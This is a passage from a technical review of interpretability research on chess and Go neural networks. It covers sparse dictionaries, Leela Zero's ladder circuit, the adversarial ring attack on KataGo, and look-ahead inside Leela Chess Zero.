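The perfect score for "in check" is less impressive because the game text marks checks with a plus sign. The 0.54 for "can give check" is almost no evidence of what the network learned, since an untrained network does nearly as well. If a third of positions allow a check, a unit that is always on would score 0.5. Like the dictionary, the probes do badly on forks and pins, so the network may not represent these properties linearly at this layer, and missing them is not evidence against the dictionary.

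Both measures also depend on properties that people listed in advance. A dictionary therefore doesn't score higher for finding something nobody had thought of, which is the main reason for using one. The results also depend on what counts as a match. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which Huben and others used sparse autoencoders and found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT.

### Comparing better and worse continuations

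An ordinary dictionary describes one position at a time, but a plan extends over several moves. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, therefore trained dictionaries on pairs of continuations, using a convolutional version of Leela's network. Each member of a pair combines the activation for a shared starting position with the activation for a later position, reached by strong play in one member and by weaker play in the other.

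Poupart divided the dictionary into common units **c** and differentiating units **d**, and added a term to the loss:

‖**c**⁺ − **c**⁻‖₁ + ‖**d**⁺ ⊙ **d**⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the stronger and weaker continuations, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The first part pushes each common unit to take the same value for both continuations. The second part penalises any differentiating unit that is active for both. Such a unit has a penalty of 3 if its values are 3 and 1, but no penalty if they are 3 and 0.

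The differentiating units can satisfy this loss without representing plans. After a few different moves, the two boards have pieces on different squares, so a unit that represents "white rook on e1" would satisfy it.

Poupart's own checks gave discouraging results. He trained a linear probe on the units to classify a continuation as the stronger or the weaker one. Its F1 score was 0.566 with the differentiating units and 0.537 with the common ones. Guessing would score about 0.5 if stronger and weaker continuations were equally frequent. The differentiating units did this poorly even though they were explicitly trained to make the distinction. (The paper's text states that the common units did better, but its table shows the reverse.) Of the common units, 153 were active less than 0.1% of the time.

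The only evidence that the units mean something is a set of examples that Poupart describes as cherry-picked. One unit seems to concern the safety of pieces, and another responds to threats by rooks. These examples suggest the method is worth trying again, but they don't show that it found plans.

### Features tied to squares

In a network with one token per square, a dictionary unit has a separate value on each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can see where on the board the unit responds as well as in which positions. Monroe and colleagues used this in Maia-3, a Chessformer network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating.

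They trained a cross-layer transcoder on the fourth and fifth of eight layers in an earlier version of Maia-3. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, it also uses the fourth layer's units to predict the fifth layer's output. If **a**₄ and **a**₅ are the values of the two layers' units, the prediction for the fifth layer is

**ŷ**₅ = W₄→₅ **a**₄ + W₅→₅ **a**₅ + **b**

so a pattern that matters in both layers doesn't need a new unit in the second.

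Monroe and colleagues report that many of the 8,192 features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved. One feature responds to an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, and another to squares where the player's knight could give check. Some features made no sense from the list of positions alone but became clear once the researchers saw the squares where they were active.

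They looked at the first 20 features in each layer, which is a fair way to choose examples because the order is arbitrary, and captioned 38 of the 40. Six captions are "not interpretable" and one is "not fully interpretable", which leaves 31 features with a description. Some of the descriptions are awkward, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". At least two describe pins, but none mentions a fork.

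The descriptions come from inspecting the squares and positions where each feature is most active. If a feature responds to pinned knights when it is most active but to something else at moderate values, this method would not reveal the second pattern. Monroe and colleagues don't report how often a feature is active without the pattern in its caption, or how often the pattern occurs without the feature being active. They also chose these two layers partly because early tests suggested the features there were the easiest to interpret, so the share of clear features could be lower in other layers. They call the interpretability results preliminary. Lin and colleagues, who decomposed all of Leela's layers, checked some of their units against exact rules, which is a better test.

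None of this shows that Maia-3 uses the features to choose a move. An intervention on its predecessor, Maia-2, provides some evidence that the earlier model uses such features. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for a weak player and the best move for a strong one. They trained a sparse autoencoder, found units related to the chess concept at stake in a position, and increased those units' values. For players rated below 1200, the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 42.7%. Random steering raised it only to 16.3%.

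That is good evidence that changing these units can change the move in a sensible direction. But the positions made this easier, because Maia-2 already finds the best move in all of them when told the player is strong. The steering may only have had to change a close decision. Jiao and colleagues also selected the units using concepts they had defined in advance, so the result doesn't show that the same is true of unnamed units.

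### Go evaluations as sums of stone patterns

Researchers can also look for unnamed patterns without examining a network's internals. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) did this with KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*. They removed stones from a board in every possible combination and recorded changes in v, the forecast of KataGo's value network, expressed as White's log-odds of winning.

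The interaction of a set S of stones is the part of the forecast that appears only when all of them are present:

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

Here v(T) is the forecast when the stones in T stay on the board and the other stones under study are removed. Suppose v is 0 with neither of two white stones, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 1.5 with both. Their interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.0. Together, the stones add 1.0 more to the forecast than the sum of their separate values, perhaps because they connect two groups. This is an AND interaction, and it disappears if either stone is removed.

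Zhou and colleagues added OR interactions, which take effect when at least one stone in the set is present. If either of two stones is enough to save a group worth 1.0, one OR interaction describes this. Using only AND interactions would take three: +1.0 for each stone and −1.0 for the pair.

The number of combinations doubles with each added stone, so the researchers varied only ten stones at a time, five of each colour, and left the rest of the board fixed. This still produced 1,024 boards for each position. They split the forecast into AND and OR parts so as to minimise the total size of the interactions.

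At first, most of the important interactions involved many stones. Such patterns are hard to learn from and seldom recur in other games. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to boards with far more stones of one colour than the other, which are rare in real games but common when stones are removed at random. On these boards, the forecast levels off instead of rising steadily with the difference in the number of stones.

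A small example shows why levelling off creates large interactions. Suppose that one extra white stone is worth 1, two are worth 2 and three are still worth 2, wherever they stand. Any pair has an interaction of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, but the three together have an interaction of 2 − (3 × 2) + (3 × 1) − 0 = −1. By this formula, the three stones count as a pattern even though they form no shape.

The remedy was to subtract a learned correction for each difference in the number of stones:

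u(T) = v(T) − aₖ, where k is the number of white stones minus the number of black stones in T

This made the interactions among many stones much weaker. A typical board then needed about 100 to 250 of the 2,046 possible interactions. Zhou and colleagues found that the sums of these interactions closely match the forecasts for all 1,024 boards. A full set of interactions reproduces any function exactly, whether or not a neural network computed it, so part of that match is guaranteed, but it is informative that so few interactions were enough. Even 100 is too many for a player to study, so the researchers looked for groups of stones that recur in several interactions and computed each group's share of the forecast.

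Professional Go players who co-authored the paper helped the team mark 50 groups of stones and interpreted some of them. Several made sense to the players, such as a white stone with low value because the stones around it already served its purpose, but others did not. In one position, a group of four stones counted for White by 1.34, but swapping one of the four for another stone on the board produced a group that counted for Black by 1.71. This could reflect Go knowledge that people lack, or it could be a side effect of running KataGo on boards with missing stones, which would have been rare in its training.

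Zhou and colleagues used only the network's inputs and outputs, so their method describes how the forecast depends on the stones, not how the network computes it. Two networks that gave the same forecasts on those 1,024 boards would have identical interactions even if their layers worked differently. An AND interaction between three stones doesn't imply that any layer contains a unit for them.

### What dictionaries miss

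Dictionaries describe the network's internal activations, but incompletely. The difference between an activation **x** and the rebuilt activation **x̂** is the part that no unit accounts for. Researchers often judge how important this part is by replacing **x** with **x̂** and measuring how much worse the network predicts moves. If the network's loss is 1.0 normally, 5.0 with the activation set to zero and 1.2 with the rebuilt activation, the dictionary recovers (5.0 − 1.2) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 95% of the loss.

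An average like this would barely change even if the dictionary entirely left out a tactic that appears in one position in 10,000. The same applies to the 1.6% reconstruction error of the Maia-3 transcoder. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* found that the board scores were better with 8,192 units than with 4,096, a difference the older measures did not show.

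Dictionaries scored 0.85 on the chess board and linear probes scored 0.98. The researchers conclude from this gap that the dictionaries did not capture all the information, but some of it may still be there, spread across units that each fall short of 95% precision. Training a linear probe on the dictionaries' reconstruction, x̂, would show how much was lost.

Shrinkage distorts the units that a dictionary does find. One remedy is to replace the penalty Σ fᵢ with Σ fᵢᵖ and lower p from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p falls, the penalty gets closer to a count of the active units, regardless of their size. This reduced shrinkage about as well as a design that needs more compute and separately computes whether a unit is on and how large its value should be.

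The units in a dictionary depend partly on its size. A small dictionary might have one unit for "a knight attacks the queen", while a larger one has separate units for different parts of the board and no general unit. This is called feature splitting. Neither set of units is obviously the correct one. Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ just because their training started from different random numbers.

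Recent work on language embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, suggests the problem may be less severe than it seemed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 units had a match in every larger one. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionaries grew but returned at the largest sizes, alongside the narrower features that had replaced them.

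They argue that a dictionary with enough room does better with a separate unit for each feature. A single unit for "knight on f3 and pawn on e4" saves a unit when both pieces are there, but describing the pawn alone then takes a second unit to cancel the knight. The argument assumes that activations are sums of a few basic features and that the penalty on active units has a suitable strength. Chess would be a good place to test it, since a program can label both the general attack on the queen and each of its narrower versions.

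A unit that nobody can interpret might represent something that the network uses but people have no word for, which would be the most valuable kind of discovery. It might also be an arbitrary mixture that happened to lower the training loss. The positions where the unit is most active would look like a jumble in either case, so researchers would learn more by changing its value in many positions. If the network's moves shifted consistently, for example towards quieter moves whenever the unit was stronger, players would at least have a clue to what it represents.

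## Ladders and surrounded groups in Go networks

Tomlin and colleagues predicted commentators' Go terms from a network's activations, and Zhou and colleagues split KataGo's forecasts into patterns of stones, but neither traced the computation through the layers. Ladders and surrounded rings of stones are better cases for doing so, because both can decide a game and the right answer is usually clear enough for a beginner to find.

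In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can't usefully play there while the group has another liberty, because the new stone would have no liberties of its own. A group with two eyes is therefore safe, since the opponent would have to fill both at once.

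A ladder is a chase in which every move is forced. This example uses a 9 × 9 board with columns A to J (Go players skip I) and rows numbered from the bottom. White has a stone on C3, and Black has stones on B3, B4 and C2.

1. Black plays D3, which leaves the white stone with one liberty, C4.
2. White extends to C4, and the two white stones now have two liberties, C5 and D4.
3. Black plays C5, White extends to D4, Black plays E4, White extends to D5, and so on up the board like a staircase.
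4. In the top right corner White runs out of room, and Black captures all 12 stones.

Now suppose White already had a stone on G7. When White's chain reaches F7, it joins that stone and has three liberties instead of two, so Black can't reduce it to one liberty with a single move. White escapes, and Black's stones are scattered and weak. The stone on G7 is called a ladder breaker. Whether D3 is a good move therefore depends on a stone four rows away, and on a 19 × 19 board the distance can be much greater.

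According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo's input already marks the stones that a ladder can capture and the moves that catch an opponent in one. Leela Zero receives only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is, so any information about ladders has to be computed by its layers.

### Channels in Leela Zero

In 2023, researchers analysed the largest Leela Zero network, which has 47 million parameters in 40 residual blocks. Each block outputs 256 grids of 19 × 19 numbers, called channels. They first applied a version of the logit lens to each block's output. The shape of the board was recognisable even at block 0, and on two example boards the eventual top moves stood out by block 10. Across 50 positions from real games, however, the full set of move probabilities came close to the final output only after block 30.

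The lens can work like this only if information about a point mostly stays at that point in the grid and a channel mostly keeps its meaning from block to block. Some channels record one player's stones through the whole network. Channel 166 resembles a map of good moves and is active only on empty points as early as block 0. Other channels change roles partway through the network.

The policy head also has to score passing, which has no point on the board. Its first step combines the 256 channels into two grids, one aligned with the board and the other shifted down by a row. The shift frees the top row, and the score for passing comes mainly from that row. The weights also give activity in the unshifted grid a small positive effect on the score for passing, strongest in the third row from the bottom.

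To test a prediction based on that leak, the researchers constructed an artificial board where the best moves lay in the third row from the bottom, along with three rotated versions. The four boards are equivalent in Go, and the relative probabilities of ordinary moves were essentially the same on all of them. But the probability of passing was two to three times as high on the first board as on the rotated ones. This is one of the few findings about game-playing networks that meet the fourth standard, because nobody would have guessed at such an error without reading the weights. The error is a quirk of the output, however, and researchers still don't know how the network computes whether passing is a good idea or how that information reaches the top edge.

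The value head also has an odd layout. It combines the channels into a single grid and computes 256 numbers from it, of which 6 raise the forecast, 49 lower it and the other 201 have practically no weight. The 55 that matter all draw on the grid in a checkerboard pattern, and the pattern that raises the forecast is shifted one column from the pattern that lowers it. Image networks often produce checkerboards because they use pooling layers or convolutions that skip points. Leela Zero has neither, so the cause is unclear.

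### What decides a ladder

The researchers made 50 pairs of boards on which Black could continue a ladder, with a breaker on only one board in each pair. Leela Zero's average log-probability for Black's ladder move was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, corresponding to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. The ladders had only two starting lengths, because Leela Zero performed much worse on shorter and longer ones. The results therefore describe ladders that the network handles fairly well.

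They then copied activations from the board with the breaker into a run on the board without it, and measured

effect = (L_patched − L_none) / (L_breaker − L_none)

where L is the log-probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means the patch made no difference. At 100%, the network treats the ladder as if the breaker were there.

The researchers patched each channel through all 40 blocks, and 104 of the 256 channels had an effect below 1%. They took this to mean that much of the network plays no part. But the other 152 channels each had an effect of at least 1%, which is too many to call the circuit compact.

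Ordinary activation patching also can't separate a component's own influence on the output from its influence through later blocks. Path patching does this by letting the changed activation travel along one chosen route only. Information can pass through each residual block or skip it, so a network with three blocks has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes, and one with 40 blocks has about a trillion. To treat the output as a sum over routes, the researchers had to deal with Leela Zero's habit of setting negative numbers to zero after each addition. If f(**x**) is what a block adds to its input **x**, they rewrote the block's contribution as

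f̃(**x**) = ReLU(**x** + f(**x**)) − **x**

which equals f(**x**) wherever the sum is not negative.

Blocks before the tenth turned out to have almost no direct effect on the ladder move. Yet the total effect of the first five or so, including everything that passes through later blocks, was very large. The early blocks seem to compute something about the breaker that the rest of the network then uses. (A few late blocks push the other way and make the network less confident in a working ladder.)

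Most of that early information is in one channel. Patching channel 118 in blocks 0–4 had an effect of 79.9%, which, given the averages above, would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next strongest channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%, which would lower it to about 27%. The patch to channel 118 changes 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks output.

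Channel 118 also responds about as early as the architecture allows. Each block has two 3 × 3 convolutions, so information moves at most two points per block. In one of the example boards, the breaker's influence needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder, and the channel looks very different on the two boards by block 4.

How the network computes channel 118 is much less clear. Using repeated path patching, the researchers found 154 components (each is one channel in one block) that help to produce it: 41 in block 0, 58 in block 1, 37 in block 2 and 18 in block 3. Together they make up roughly a seventh of the first four blocks. The researchers tested them with causal scrubbing, which runs everything outside a proposed circuit on a different input and checks how much of the behaviour survives. With the breaker's activations in only these 154 components, the effect was 31.5%, about 40%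 of the effect of patching channel 118 itself.

Channel 118 does not detect ladders either. When the researchers moved one black stone so that no ladder remained, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. It may respond to stones lying along a certain diagonal, whether or not a ladder is heading for them. Some other part of the network must recognise the start of the ladder and combine that with the information about the diagonal, but nobody has found that part.

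The analysis covers one of four diagonal directions, from upper right to lower left. Convolutions don't treat a rotated pattern as the same one, so the network must learn each direction separately. Preliminary work suggested that the other three directions have similar early channels. By the four standards, the network clearly uses channel 118, but the steps that compute it are only partly known.

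Nobody appears to have published a fuller account of the circuit since. In the closest later work, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two ten-block networks trained on a million human games. One was purely convolutional, and the other also had transformer blocks, whose attention can connect distant points in a single step. They trained a probe on each network to predict whether the defender escapes a ladder. On 166,500 held-out ladders, half of which the defender escapes, the probe was right 59.15% of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one.

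The 59.15% figure is hard to interpret because Ju and colleagues counted every unsure answer as wrong. The probes may also have computed part of the answer themselves. The comparison makes it plausible that attention helps with ladders, but it doesn't show how either network computes a ladder's outcome.

### The ring that KataGo thinks is safe

An explanation of how Go networks judge groups should also account for their worst mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run the copy's network on any position, but had no access to the weights. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

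The resulting program, called the cyclic adversary, plays badly by normal standards. In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The adversary, playing White, then built a small group that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it with a connected ring of stones. From about move 74, the adversary slowly enclosed the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game. In games like this, KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

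| KataGo's search per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 simulations | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 simulations already make KataGo much stronger than any human. The adversary used only 600 and loses to amateurs, so it doesn't beat KataGo through general strength. Search helps KataGo somewhat, but the search depends on the same network to evaluate positions.

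Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it ranked as a beginner on a public server and chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. People transfer the attack to other programs far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it from game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, in one case after giving it nine free stones. He also beat Leela Zero, and other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt in the same way.

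### Counting the same liberties twice

David Wu, who developed KataGo, has proposed an explanation. Convolutions pass information only between neighbours, so the network has to count a large group's liberties by passing partial counts from stone to stone. For example, if a stone has one liberty of its own and the count from the stones to its east is 3, the network passes a count of 4 to the west.

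In a simple version, stones along a chain have numbers i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stone i has ℓ(i) liberties that touch no other stone, and the count travelling in one direction after t steps is mₜ(i). Then

mₜ₊₁(i) = mₜ(i − 1) + ℓ(i)

On an open chain, the count stops growing once it has come all the way from the end, and combining the counts from both directions gives the right total. A ring has no end, so the count keeps growing. For a ring of 20 stones with 4 liberties, it reaches 4 after one lap, 8 after two and 16 after four. Leela Zero has 80 convolutions in its blocks, enough for four laps if the count moves one stone per convolution.

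A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. That takes extra memory, and Wu argues that training does little to encourage the network to learn such a method. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

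The best evidence comes from Wu's comparison of edited positions in which one group surrounds another. KataGo misjudged the positions when the surrounding group linked back to itself in a ring, and judged them correctly when he broke that link, even though the inner group was still surrounded. This was true whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group.

In one artificial position from Wang and colleagues, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones breaks the ring without changing the score, any group's liberties, which groups live or die, or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluate the two boards very differently. The closed ring therefore seems to cause the error, rather than the number of liberties or the danger to the group.

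One critic doubted that this was a complete explanation, since KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo fails specifically when a large ring is present. That seems right, but the edits show only that the ring matters, not that the network counts anything repeatedly. A network that had only learned that large enclosing shapes are usually safe might fail on the same boards.

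Another difficulty with the idea that the network overcounts liberties is that KataGo's input encodes whether a stone's group has one, two or three liberties, so the network receives the true number shortly before the capture. Its forecast often stays high anyway. An inflated count of eyes would fit better. A group with two or more eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, so counting one eye twice would justify a confident forecast. Having many liberties doesn't guarantee safety, because a group without eyes can still die if the groups around it are safe.

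Nobody has confirmed either version inside a network. Wu is more than 70% confident in the general idea but acknowledges that he has no direct evidence for it. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on pairs of boards with the ring intact and broken. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, and earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels differed between the original network and a version that had trained on ring positions. As a check, they made a similar edit on a board where the ring was already broken, and the channels hardly responded.

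These channels probably reflect the misjudgement, but they may not be where it starts, as Wang and colleagues point out. The retrained network's activations diverge from the original's after about layer 11, and the gap is already pronounced by layers 21 and 22. The team also only compared activations, whereas patching the channels from the broken ring into the intact one would show whether they affect KataGo's forecast. Testing for repeated counting would require something more specific, such as a channel whose value on a ring rises by the same amount with each lap and stops rising when someone removes a stone.

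### Retrained networks and transformers

From December 2022, about 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from ring positions, many of which Wu had selected by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against the new network when KataGo played without search, and none of 50 when it used 32 simulations per move. The quick improvement supports Wu's point that rings had been too rare in training. It is weak evidence for or against repeated counting, since more examples would probably help whatever the cause.

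Adversaries that trained further beat the defence. Wang and colleagues produced one, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues produced several more in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025). All the adversaries below capture rings.

| Network under attack | Its search per move | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 simulations | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 simulations | 65% |
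| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 simulations | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 simulations | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 simulations | 78% |

For the fourth row, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against the adversary, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had faced, usually in more than 95% of games, but a new adversary could still win with a slightly different ring. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside, none of which would make the problem much harder for a person. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring, but not a method that works for all of them.

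The vision transformer is the most direct test of whether convolutions cause this weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on games it played against itself, so it had no convolutional program to imitate. *Vision transformer*, a page from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the program won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 2.5% of its games against the original adversary and 78% against one that had trained against it, and Pelrine beat it without computer help.

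Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause and suspect training by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots. The result shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. But it leaves open whether KataGo counts repeatedly, because a transformer can also learn to pass counts between neighbours, or can fail on rings for a different reason. Before the experiment, Wu had said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better.

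The mixed network that Ju and colleagues trained did somewhat better than their convolutional one. In games starting from 24 ring positions, the original adversary beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91% of the time. Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own the stones in the ring, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one, but always predicting 0 would give an error of about 1. On average, the mixed network's predictions were closer to undecided than to correct. The mixed network was also tested only against an adversary that had trained against KataGo, and KataGo's retrained networks had looked safe against that adversary too.

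## Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Zero's network has to work out how a ladder, a long chain of forced moves, will end without playing it out. Chess tactics pose a similar problem over fewer moves, because a move that looks terrible on the current board can win thanks to what follows. When run without search, Leela Chess Zero's policy network has to find such a move in a single pass through its layers. It might use information about future moves, or it might react only to patterns in the current position.

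Jenner and colleagues investigated this with puzzles such as the following, which White wins in three moves (counting Black's reply as one).

1. White moves a knight to g6 and checks the king on h8.
2. A black pawn captures the knight. Black has no other legal move, because White's queen keeps the king off g8.
3. White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate along the h-file, which the pawn opened when it captured.

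After the first two moves, White is a knight down. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that uses look-ahead should have information about that move in its activations when it picks the first one. Jenner and colleagues guessed that this information would be at h4, the rook's target square (where it lands). Leela's policy head scores each move from the activations at its starting and target squares, and they thought the middle layers might store future moves in the same way.

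### Puzzles that a small network fails

Many of the 900,000 Lichess puzzles they started from are easy enough to solve by rules of thumb. To remove these, they used a second chess network called Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- The small network gives each of the player's moves in the winning line a probability of at most 10%.
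- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at sample puzzles and did not adjust them to improve their results.

The first condition makes it less likely that Leela succeeds by using rules of thumb, but it can't rule that out. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as the small network, so it could have learned many more patterns.

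The conditions also favour sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% before filtering. The small network probably rejects moves that give up a piece, so puzzles with sacrifices pass the filter more often.

### Choosing the altered boards

Activation patching needs a second board that differs from the first in some useful way. If the two boards have little in common, almost every activation differs and patching shows nothing specific. Jenner and colleagues therefore made small changes at random. They added a pawn, removed a pawn or moved another piece to an empty square, which typically gave a few hundred legal boards per puzzle. They then kept only boards that passed these tests:

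- Leela's probability for the original winning move falls below 10%.
- The small network's log-odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2, which would lower a probability of 10% to about 8%.
- Leela's value head does not rate the altered position much better for the player. This excludes boards where the original move loses its appeal only because, say, the opponent's queen is now free to take.

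Of the boards that passed, they used the one that changed the small network's move probabilities the least. The resulting alteration strongly affects Leela's choice of move but would barely affect a weak player's.

In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6. It lies between h4 and the black king, so it has to be empty for the mate to work. With a piece on h6, the knight sacrifice is a blunder, even though White can still play it and Black can still capture.

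This selection probably favours altered boards whose changes concern the third move, because the least obvious way to spoil a three-move combination is often to spoil its last move. It would therefore be unsurprising if information about the third move mattered somewhere in the network. The open question was where, since Leela could have passed information about h6 directly to g6 without involving h4.

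Leela normally receives the previous seven positions along with the current one, but an altered board has no real positions before it, so Jenner and colleagues trained the network a little further until it no longer needed them. The modified version plays as well as the original, and the heads they had already interpreted seemed to work as before.

### The target square of the third move

In the knight puzzle, patching has its largest effect at h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers, and at g6 in the late layers. The inputs differ only at h6, and the policy head will score the knight move at g6. The information about the blocked file thus seems to reach g6 through h4, even though the rook is still on d4.

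The same sequence appears in the averages over all puzzles. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the strongest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, and found an average of 0.55.

| Probability of the correct move before patching | After a fall of 0.55 | After a fall of 1.88 |
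|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 70% | 57% | 26% |
| 90% | 84% | 58% |

The comparison is a strict test because it sets one square chosen in advance against the best of 61 chosen afterwards. It is good evidence that Leela uses information at the third move's target square in these puzzles. The effect does not appear in every puzzle, and it is weaker in the 17% where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move.

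The starting squares of moves matter much less than their target squares, for both the first and third moves. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, and the result is a little odd because the policy head uses both squares.

### One attention weight in head L12H12

If Leela uses information at h4 to decide on a move to g6, attention must carry it there, because no other part of the network moves information between squares. Jenner and colleagues therefore patched the output of each attention head in turn. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12, counting from 0) had by far the largest average effect.

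One of L12H12's 4,096 attention weights sets how much information the first move's target square receives from the third move's target square (the weight from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle). This weight was the largest of the 4,096 in 29.8% of puzzles, compared with about 0.02% if every weight were equally likely to be the largest.

Jenner and colleagues then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the head to zero together had a much smaller effect.

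A fall from 50% to 18% would usually make Leela prefer another move. A move that starts above 82% would remain the first choice after a fall of 1.5 in log odds, because it would still have more than half the probability. The published results report the size of the falls but not how often the first choice changed. They also imply that the fall was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles, so L12H12 is probably only one of several routes.

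The third move's target square and L12H12 also mattered when Jenner and colleagues measured the value head's forecast probability of winning instead of the probability of the correct move. Another attention head, L14H3, also had a large effect on the forecast.

The result for L12H12 does not hold for puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, removing the weight that links the third move to the first does less damage than removing the other 4,095 weights. The head may have a different function in such positions.

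### What a rook would do on h4

Evaluating the rook move requires determining what a rook on h4 would attack. The 78 heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks are natural candidates for this. In a rook head, the large weights link squares on the same rank or file.

Leela's input already contains some of this geometry. For each square, it includes 64 zeros and ones that mark which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move. The network still has to learn which pieces can make which of these moves.

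Jenner and colleagues found at most a handful of queen heads and suspect that Leela combines rook and bishop heads to handle queen moves. Leela also seems to need separate heads for ordinary pawn moves and pawn captures. The puzzles contained too few king moves to study king heads properly.

To test whether the 78 heads help with future moves, the researchers cut the flow of information out of the third move's target square, but only in heads that match the piece making that move. In each head, they kept the connection back to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself. For a rook going from d4 to h4, they removed 63 weights in each of 29 rook heads, or 1,827 in all. The network should then have trouble working out what the rook would do after it reaches h4.

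The test used only puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the third move, so that this move still had consequences to work out. The knight puzzle, which ends at the third move, illustrates the method but was not part of the test. In 60% of the test puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5.

Two comparisons had little effect. One cut the same square's connections in the heads for the other two pieces, and the other cut a random square's connections in the matching heads. The first is particularly helpful because, for a rook move, it cuts connections in 49 heads, while the test cuts them in 29, so general disruption should do more damage in the comparison than in the test.

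This effect is larger than the one from L12H12, but the intervention is also much larger. It shows that Leela depends on the connections a rook on h4 would have, even though no rook is there. Jenner and colleagues caution that the same heads probably have many simpler uses, such as finding which pieces the rook attacks now.

### Reading the third move from the activations

Patching shows that the third move's target square matters, but not that its activations identify the move. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. An attention head decides how strongly to link two squares by comparing their activations, and the probe does the same. If **h**(y) is the list of 768 activations at square y, and t₁ is the target square of the first move, the probe gives y the score

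score(y) = (U **h**(y))ᵀ (V **h**(t₁))

The matrices U and V each compress a list of 768 numbers to 32. Apart from a constant, a square's score is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two compressed lists. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and the square with the highest probability is the probe's prediction. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two original lists separately.

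In the knight puzzle, the probe starts from g6, a square taken from Leela's output, and should give its highest score to h4. A second probe of the same form then starts from h4 and should pick d4, where the rook stands.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose through most of the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, it was 15%. They describe the 92% as the accuracy for the third move, but their plot of the results gives it for the move's target square, which is the harder part. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the test on 23,601 solved puzzles and got 90%. (They also ran all three kinds of test on puzzles that Leela gets wrong and found similar patterns.)

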